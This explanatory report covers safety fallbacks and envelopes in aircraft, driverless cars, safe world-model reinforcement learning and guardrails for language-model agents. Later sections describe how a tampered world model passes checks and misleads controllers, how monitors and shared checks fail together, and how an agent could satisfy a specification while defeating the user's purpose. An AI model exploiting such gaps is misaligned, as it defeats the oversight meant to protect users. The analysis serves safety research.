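Checking the fallback's plans during operation reduces this risk if the check uses a separate model. In the F-16 test, for example, the decision module simulated the equations of flight. A designer can also keep a simpler fallback behind the learned one. DMPS, for example, returns to its original fallback when the planner finds no safe sequence. For a bag of sweets, however, the check would also have to use a learned model, and the simplest fallback, holding the bag still, works only if the sweets are not already sliding out.

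## Fallbacks and envelopes in aircraft and driverless cars

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulation or on small robots. Fighter jets, airliners and driverless taxis have used fallback controllers and envelopes in service, and official investigators have examined some of the failures in detail. None of these cases clearly tests a planner that searches in a learned world model. The F-16 and the Airbus A330 had human pilots and hand-written protective software. Cruise's driverless cars used a learned model to predict how other road users would move, but the published investigation redacts most of the planner's design. Waymo's account of its 2025 outage does not describe its planner. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about fallbacks, triggers and sensor inputs.

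### The F-16's automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a fallback controller for a human pilot. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

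The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. An activation is a nuisance if the pilot was about to pull up anyway, and frequent nuisances could lead pilots to switch the system off. The system is therefore designed to act only after an attentive pilot would already have started to recover.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots over flat ground. It loses about 480 feet during the second it needs to roll upright. It then pulls up along a circular arc with an acceleration of 4 g (four times that of gravity), which takes another 1,040 feet. The recovery must therefore start by about 1,500 feet, plus whatever margin the designer adds. Triggering the recovery one second earlier, at 2,000 feet, would interrupt a pilot who planned to pull up at 1,800.

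The margin disappears if the model is too optimistic, as with the braking limit for a car on a wet road. At only 3 g, the same jet would need about 1,860 feet.

According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes three quarters of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The laboratory helped develop the system, and its count of successes does not show how often recoveries fail or the system activates unnecessarily.

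Auto GCAS is good evidence that a fallback can protect against almost any failure of the main controller, including a pilot losing consciousness. But the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and they know how an F-16 responds to its controls. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects has none of these advantages.

### Qantas Flight 72

An automatic protection can itself cause an accident if its inputs are wrong. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone without a fastened seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

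The A330's flight computers protect it against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. If this angle, called the angle of attack, becomes too high, the computers lower the nose regardless of what the pilot commands. In effect, they enforce an action envelope that depends on the aircraft's state.

Three separate units supply the angle of attack. On Flight 72, one of them began to send false values, probably because it attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The other two worked normally. The ATSB explains how the computers checked the readings:

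1. They compare the three readings 25 times per second.
2. They normally use the average of the first two.
3. If either of those two is too far from the middle reading, they keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. If a unit's reading stays too far from the middle one for more than a second, they ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
5. When the 1.2 seconds end, they use the next average of the first two without checking it against the third.

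These steps deal correctly with a single short spike. On Flight 72, a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the false reading was 50.6, so the computers used an average of about 26. Two protections responded at once, moving the elevators (the control surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by 4 and 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's stick had no effect on pitch. The aircraft descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before it began to climb back.

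If the computers had used the middle reading, they would have obtained the correct angle. The designers had avoided this because of a more common problem. The second and third sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage, so in a sideslip both can be wrong by similar amounts, which makes the middle reading wrong too.

An alarm had gone off two minutes earlier. The autopilot's computers detected that the units disagreed and disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after the fault began. The stall protection relied on separate checks and kept using the faulty unit.

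During the first pitch-down, the main flight computer detected a fault in its own elevator commands and handed over to the backup computers. These ran identical software on the same data, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, though less severely.

However, the designers had limited the harm a false activation could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before it acts, and by then the computers have rejected any unit that has sent false readings for more than one second. The other protection works only at high speed. The same fault therefore could not have pushed the aircraft down just before landing.

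The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations did not reveal the flaw during development in 1991 and 1992. If a flaw causes one accident in 28 million hours, a 10,000-hour test has about a 0.04% chance of revealing it. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous but not catastrophic, and the rate was acceptable for that class. For failures that would prevent a safe landing, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours.

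Airbus soon told crews to switch off any unit with this type of fault. It later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects an oscillating sensor for the rest of the flight, as ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes. When the fault recurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. This is only weak evidence for the new procedure, because a similar fault in 2006 had not caused a pitch-down either.

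Any state-dependent envelope can fail as the one on Flight 72 did, although that system involved no machine learning. A margin for ordinary measurement error does not protect against a reading that is wrong by 48 degrees. A safety filter that takes its state from a single camera lacks even the check the A330 had, which was two correct readings to compare with the false one.

### The Cruise collision

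In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath, causing serious injuries. Its sensors worked, but its software misjudged where she was and chose the wrong fallback.

Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with California's utilities regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives Exponent's timeline, measured from when the taxi hit the pedestrian.

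| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could prevent a collision |
| −0.25 s | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed fault triggers an immediate stop |
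| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to its final rest |

After a collision, Cruise's software chose how to stop based partly on what the car had hit and on which side. If it had recognised a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

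The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this manoeuvre did not require it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the position as a place to stop.

Pulling over is often a sensible fallback because a car that stops in traffic may cause another collision. In this case, pulling over would have been safe if the software's estimate of the state had been correct, but a person was under the car, so the only safe fallback was to stay still. The software had used a wrong position to classify the collision, and it chose the fallback based on that classification.

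Choosing the best manoeuvre for the most likely state can be a mistake even when the estimate is usually right. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a person is under the car, and that driving forward would then do 100 times the expected harm of waiting in the lane. Moving has at least twice the expected harm of waiting, so the car should wait even though there is probably nobody underneath.

The taxi stood still for only about 0.05 seconds, too briefly for a remote operator to look. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them.

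The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. That check did not depend on the wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position, but it triggered too late, about four seconds after the car had started moving again.

Exponent identified the mistaken side-impact classification as the root cause of the dragging. The learned prediction model was more relevant to the first impact. It predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian, but the system did not account for a possible collision between them when it planned the taxi's path. Exponent found that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if the system had reacted to that collision.

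Cruise updated its software and issued a recall in November 2023. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 950 affected vehicles and describes the defect as an attempt to pull over after a collision when the car should have stayed where it was. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because officials said the company had not told them that the car moved a second time.

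### The Waymo outage

Stopping to ask a person for help is a reasonable fallback for one driverless car, but it can fail when hundreds do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before proceeding.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

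The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages. This figure and the number of crossings can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because some of the stoppages may have happened away from dark signals. City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its emergency line 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

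San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). A Waymo representative later told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Normal operation gives little warning of such a backlog. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and each car needs help 1% of the time. On average, ten cars need help at once. If their problems are independent, more than 20 cars need help less than 0.2% of the time. Now suppose a power cut leaves 300 cars needing help at once, and each request takes a minute. The workers need 15 minutes to answer them all, even if no new requests arrive. In practice, the waiting cars block traffic, which may cause further requests.

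Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

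Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for emergency services.

These changes address power cuts, but another event could affect many cars differently. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stationary taxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. Adding remote workers will not help cars that cannot contact them, so each car needs a fallback it can complete alone, such as clearing the junction and parking.

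Fleets that use learned world models could have the same problem. If every car runs the same model, they all share the same gaps in training, so one unfamiliar event could trigger fallbacks across the fleet. A safety test on a single car would not reveal this, because a stopped car that is harmless alone can help block a road when others stop too.

### Cars that did not stop in 2026

Other recent incidents involved Waymo cars that kept going when they should have stopped. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports on a recall in June 2026, after cars drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed.

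On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether a software update stopped the cars from illegally passing school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the update. Waymo's earlier recall filing reported no collisions.

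It is not yet clear whether the software failed to recognise these situations or recognised them and chose the wrong action. The school bus incidents illustrate a risk of making cars more decisive. Cars that send fewer confirmation requests are less likely to overwhelm the remote workers, but they also give those workers fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo's response to the power cut cannot have caused the first of these incidents, which came before it.

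## Systems that combine the constraints

Each constraint has gaps that another can fill, so several research groups have combined two or more in one system. They have tested these systems almost entirely in simulation. The best evidence on which component prevents violations comes from ablations, which remove one component and leave the rest in place.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost limit to an agent of the Dreamer family. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents XMPSC, the filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues later compared with UPSi. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies a cost limit under pessimistic predictions to keep a robot safe while it is still learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025)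 presents SPOWL, which switches between a planner and a learned policy.

| System | Use of the world model | What must pass | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Searches 15-step plans, or trains a policy on 15-step rollouts | Predicted cost below a limit | None; prefers the plans with the lowest predicted cost |
| XMPSC | Searches short plans near the proposed action | Every model's predicted states permitted | The last safe plan it found |
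| ActSafe | Trains a policy on predicted trajectories | Predicted cost within the limit under the worst plausible model | None |
| SPOWL | Searches three-step plans | Reward and cost at least as good as the policy's | The learned policy |

### A cost limit inside the search

SafeDreamer's planner adapts the cross-entropy method:

1. It draws 500 candidate sequences of 15 actions.
2. The world model predicts the reward and the cost at every step.
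3. The planner scales each candidate's cost up to a full episode and compares it with a limit.
4. If too few candidates pass, it keeps those with the lowest cost. Otherwise, it discards the ones that failed and keeps those with the highest reward.
5. It draws new candidates around the ones it kept. After six rounds, it executes the first action of a plan drawn from the final distribution.

With a cost limit of 2 for a 1,000-step episode, a 15-step plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03. Huang and colleagues kept the limit above zero in the image-based tasks because the learned cost model gives small positive values even in safe states, so a limit of zero might have rejected every plan.

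A second version also subtracts a multiple of the long-term cost, which a safety critic estimates. A third trains a policy on rollouts, with an automatically adjusted penalty. During operation, the policy acts alone, without search.

The best-known result comes from the third version, whose costs on five navigation tasks with camera images were 94.3% lower than those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at similar reward. This is therefore evidence for training a policy under a cost limit, not for constrained search.

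The basic search earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles, possibly because it could predict their movements before each action. The trained policy was better at pushing a box, which requires the robot to wedge itself into a gap that the planner had difficulty finding.

One comparison suggests that the safety critic helps. A planner that used the true simulator instead of a world model, but had no critic, struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Even perfect 15-step predictions apparently missed later hazards. However, this planner also drew only 150 candidates, so the missing critic may not fully explain the result.

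The ablations suggest that the latent is the most important component. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its camera images, costs no longer fell during training. A larger latent reduced costs further. Both results fit the earlier evidence on hazards missing from the latent.

### Several models with a veto

Like UPSi, XMPSC is a predictive safety filter. It checks each action that a learned policy proposes. Five neural networks each predict a region that should contain the machine at every step, and XMPSC rejects a plan unless all five regions are permitted.

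Such regions can quickly grow too large to be useful. XMPSC limits their growth by assuming that the controller will correct deviations along the way. It executes the action

u = v + K(x − z)

where v is the planned action, x is the real state, z is the planned state and K sets the strength of the correction. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1 and the system stretches existing errors by a factor of 1.1. After ten steps the region extends 1.6 units from the plan. If the correction reduces the factor to 0.6, it never extends more than 0.25.

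The method needs no examples of failure. In each task, a weak but safe controller first collected 8,000 samples, which would take less than three minutes on a real machine at 50 steps per second. The terminal set, in which every plan must end, then grows as XMPSC finds safe plans from new states. It is the smallest convex region around those states, so it may also include untested states. Gronauer and colleagues delay each expansion to give the networks time to improve.

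In four simulated tasks, XMPSC had significantly fewer constraint violations during training than most of the five methods it was compared with. Adding a physical model reduced violations about tenfold, even though the model's parameters were wrong by 20%. With this model, XMPSC had no violations on a pendulum and almost none on a drone.

An ablation on the pendulum covered 54 combinations of settings, with five runs each. Larger ensembles led to fewer violations, and the physical model again reduced them about tenfold. Longer plans sped up learning but caused more violations. The physical model apparently helped so much because it added knowledge missing from the networks' training data. This evidence comes from the simplest of the four tasks, with only two state variables.

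The veto also means that a bad prediction from one network can block every plan. XMPSC then follows its last safe plan, and if the search keeps failing until that plan runs out, it replaces the limits with large penalties for violating them. The search usually failed on at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, on a two-jointed arm, it failed on about 39%. Computation is also an obstacle, because doubling the plan length multiplies it by eight. Gronauer and colleagues used networks with at most 20 neurons per hidden layer.

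### Safety during exploration

ActSafe addresses the problem that a learning robot needs a better model to confirm that a new behaviour is safe, but must try new behaviours to improve that model.

ActSafe estimates cost pessimistically, accepting a policy only if every plausible model predicts a cost within the limit. Suppose five models predict costs of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 27, and the limit is 25. ActSafe rejects the policy, even though the average of 16.4 is within the limit. Among the policies that pass, it picks the one whose outcomes the models are least certain about. The new data make the models more accurate, so more policies pass. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe stops choosing policies for their uncertainty and maximises reward under the same pessimistic limit.

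As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, though the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. The proof requires a policy already known to be safe, smooth dynamics, and error estimates that hold for the true system. The number of exploratory episodes it requires can be very large, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies that number by at least 64 if everything else stays the same.

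An ablation isolates the effect of pessimism in ActSafe. On pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average prediction did incur safety costs, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint, but both reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

For camera images, ActSafe replaces the statistical model with an ensemble of neural networks, and the proof no longer covers it. This version also needs 200,000 initial steps during which violations are not counted. After those steps, it had far fewer violations than three other methods on three navigation tasks, but slightly less reward than LAMBDA. One of the three methods was SafeDreamer's trained policy, which generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on cost and reward.

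### Switching between a plan and a policy

SPOWL addresses the question of when to trust the planner at all. It trains a policy under a strict cost limit and runs a planner with three-step rollouts alongside it. Two learned estimates, Q for future reward and Qc for future cost, then compare the planner's action with the policy's. The robot executes the planned action only if

Q(plan) ≥ Q(policy) and Qc(plan) ≤ Qc(policy)

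Suppose the policy's action has an estimated reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 0.4. A planned action with a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.3 passes. One with a reward of 15 and a cost of 0.5 fails because its cost is higher than that of the policy's action, so the system uses the policy's action instead.

The rule compares actions with each other, not with a fixed limit, so a planned action with an estimated cost of 4.9 passes if the policy's own action has an estimated cost of 5. The policy is a fallback in a weaker sense than in a Simplex system, because nobody has checked that it can recover from the current state.

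The clearest of the ablations, by Latyshev and colleagues, shows that both the planner and the policy contribute. It compared switching between the two with using either alone. In a simple navigation task, planning alone did better than the policy alone because the world model was easy to learn. With a four-legged robot, the policy alone learned faster. The combination earned the highest reward in most tasks and was far better than either part at pushing a box. More than 60% of its actions came from the planner.

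When SPOWL's moving standard for plans was replaced with a fixed cost limit, low limits stopped the robot from exploring and high limits led to many more violations. A limit of 1 per three-step plan, for example, permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

The table gives reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2, the planner SPOWL builds on, has no safety constraint.

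| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | TD-MPC2 reward | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, few obstacles | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 | 27.4 | 179.0 |
| Point robot, pushing a box | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 20.8 | 34.2 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 33.4 | 103.3 |
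| Car | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 34.8 | 51.2 |
| Four-legged "Doggo" robot | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |
| Four-legged "Ant" robot | 38.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 61.0 | 70.9 |

SafeDreamer had no safety cost in four tasks, but in two of them it had hardly learned to move towards the goal. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the robots used distance sensors instead of the camera images for which SafeDreamer is best known. On the Ant robot, it could not start collecting data because it requires episodes of more than 16 steps and some ended sooner.

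SPOWL's final safety costs are low, but it accumulates high costs during training. In the first task, its training cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps. A robot trained this way in the real world would do nearly all its damage during training. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations as a limitation.

### Checks that fail together

Adding checks makes a system safer only to the extent that they miss different hazards. If three independent checks each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 0.1%. But if half of each check's misses are hazards that all three miss, for instance because the checks read the same latent, together they miss about 5%.

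In general, if each of k checks misses a share m of hazards, and a share s defeats every check, the combined miss rate is

s + (1 − s)·((m − s)/(1 − s))ᵏ

provided the remaining misses are independent. With m = 0.10 and s = 0.05, two checks miss 5.3%, three miss 5.01% and a fourth makes almost no difference. A check with its own sensor, which also missed 10% of hazards but independently of the others, would cut the 5.01% to 0.5%.

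A designer can measure how often the checks miss the same hazards by running every check on the same recorded set. If each of three checks misses 100 hazards out of 1,000, and the misses are independent, about one hazard should get past all three. If 50 do, the checks share a weakness that can't be seen from their individual miss rates.

The components of most of these systems share representations or training data. In SafeDreamer, the predicted cost, the safety critic and the policy all depend on one latent. SPOWL uses the same encoder for its planner, its policy and the estimates that choose between them. The networks in XMPSC and ActSafe have different weights but learn from the same experience. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data create common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several components at once. They add that no stage of a system can check for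 all of its own blind spots. XMPSC's physical model is a partial exception, because its equations did not come from the training data.

A world model that has been deliberately tampered with is a more serious shared fault. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) showed in simulation that someone who tampers with a world model before release can mislead a controller that another team later builds on it. The tampered model still passed the team's checks on ordinary data. Any critic, trigger or fallback that relies on the tampered model's latents or predictions could be misled too, and an ensemble adapted from the same released model might agree on the same false prediction. Only a check with separate inputs and a separate model would clearly be unaffected.

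### Guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents now shop, write software and operate other programs, so they can cause harm through their actions as well as their words. A guardrail is a filter around the model, usually a classifier that blocks text it labels unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that blocking an action is not always safe. If an agent driving a car refuses to steer, the car may hit an obstacle.

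Their guardrail, ReGuard, instead pairs a safety critic with a learned fallback, both from one small language model with about a billion parameters. During training, the model acts in a simulator that measures real outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle. It learns to predict the worst future safety margin using the discounted equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced for robots, but with text descriptions as states and word sequences as actions. When the critic predicts that the agent's proposed action will lead to a violation, ReGuard writes a replacement.

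A shopping task shows why the critic has to look ahead. The agent has a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items that cost $469.89. It can remove at most five before checkout. An unprotected agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on the next state alone would have shown only progress. But after the third removal, the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer meet the budget. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

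ReGuard met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model without safety training. With so few carts, the difference could be chance. The much larger GPT-4o also met the budget for seven.

The driving test is more informative. The agent reads obstacle positions as text and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The table shows how each recovery policy performed when it controlled the car throughout.

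| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, labelled by the policy above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, labelled by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the policy that had exact positions. Labels from a language model were a poor substitute for simulated outcomes, though newer models might do much better than the two in the table, which had no training for this task.

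Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard as a filter around three other language models. It raised the success rate of all three without retraining for any of them. A classifier that only predicted whether the next step would cause a crash had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it rejected an action, and real cars do not stop instantly. The classifier's success rate was no better than that of the unprotected models.

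The most useful ablation paired that classifier with a fallback policy that had an 81.9% success rate. The combination hardly helped, because the classifier usually raised the alarm too late for any recovery.

ReGuard's critic classified states as recoverable or unrecoverable with an F1 score of 0.99. But when the agent proposed an action from which ReGuard's fallback could not recover, the critic flagged it only 56% of the time. The F1 score did not reflect how often the critic overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

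In a third test, the agent could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent. The test measured persuasion more than foresight, since the researchers told ReGuard the correct action.

All three tests had a simulator and a rule that a program could check. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that each guardrail covers one fixed rule, and that many agent tasks have no reliable simulator. An agent that manages email, for example, would need a simulator of how people respond to its messages.

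### Guardrail objectives and Guaranteed Safe AI

Two proposals would base the safety of much more capable AI on designs of this kind. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described an agent that uses a world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The designers fix part of the cost permanently, and a trained critic estimates the future value of that part. In later talks, LeCun called fixed safety terms of this kind guardrail objectives. He argues that the agent cannot escape them because it can act only by minimising the whole objective. Huang and colleagues cite this architecture as a forerunner of safe agents with world models.

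A guardrail in the objective still depends on the world model's predictions. A rule against swinging a knife near people works only if the model represents both the knife and the people. The planner may also find plans that satisfy the guardrail in the model but not in reality. If the guardrail is only one of several terms in the objective, gains on the other terms can outweigh it, as with any fixed penalty.

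*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People could then check the proof without having to understand the AI system.

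The main objection is that such a guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification. Wang and colleagues likewise note that formal guarantees in general apply only under their assumptions about the state, the dynamics and the disturbances. The braking limit that failed on a wet road is a simple example. Critics also doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of human bodies or societies, where the most serious harms from AI would occur.

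Proponents accept that the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, but argue that it still improves on testing alone because the assumptions are written down and outsiders can challenge them. The model can also allow for a wide range of outcomes rather than predict exactly what will happen, and the proof holds as long as reality stays within that range. During operation, a monitor can compare observations with the model and hand control to a verified fallback when they disagree.

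This reply is strongest for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as the F-16's ground avoidance. Allowing for a wide range of outcomes can make a system too cautious, like the car that had to allow for ice on dry days, and a monitor may detect a wrong model only when it is too late to recover. The monitor also cannot detect a wrong specification. If a shopping agent met its $50 budget by removing the one item its user needed, it would still satisfy the proof, and no observation would contradict the model.
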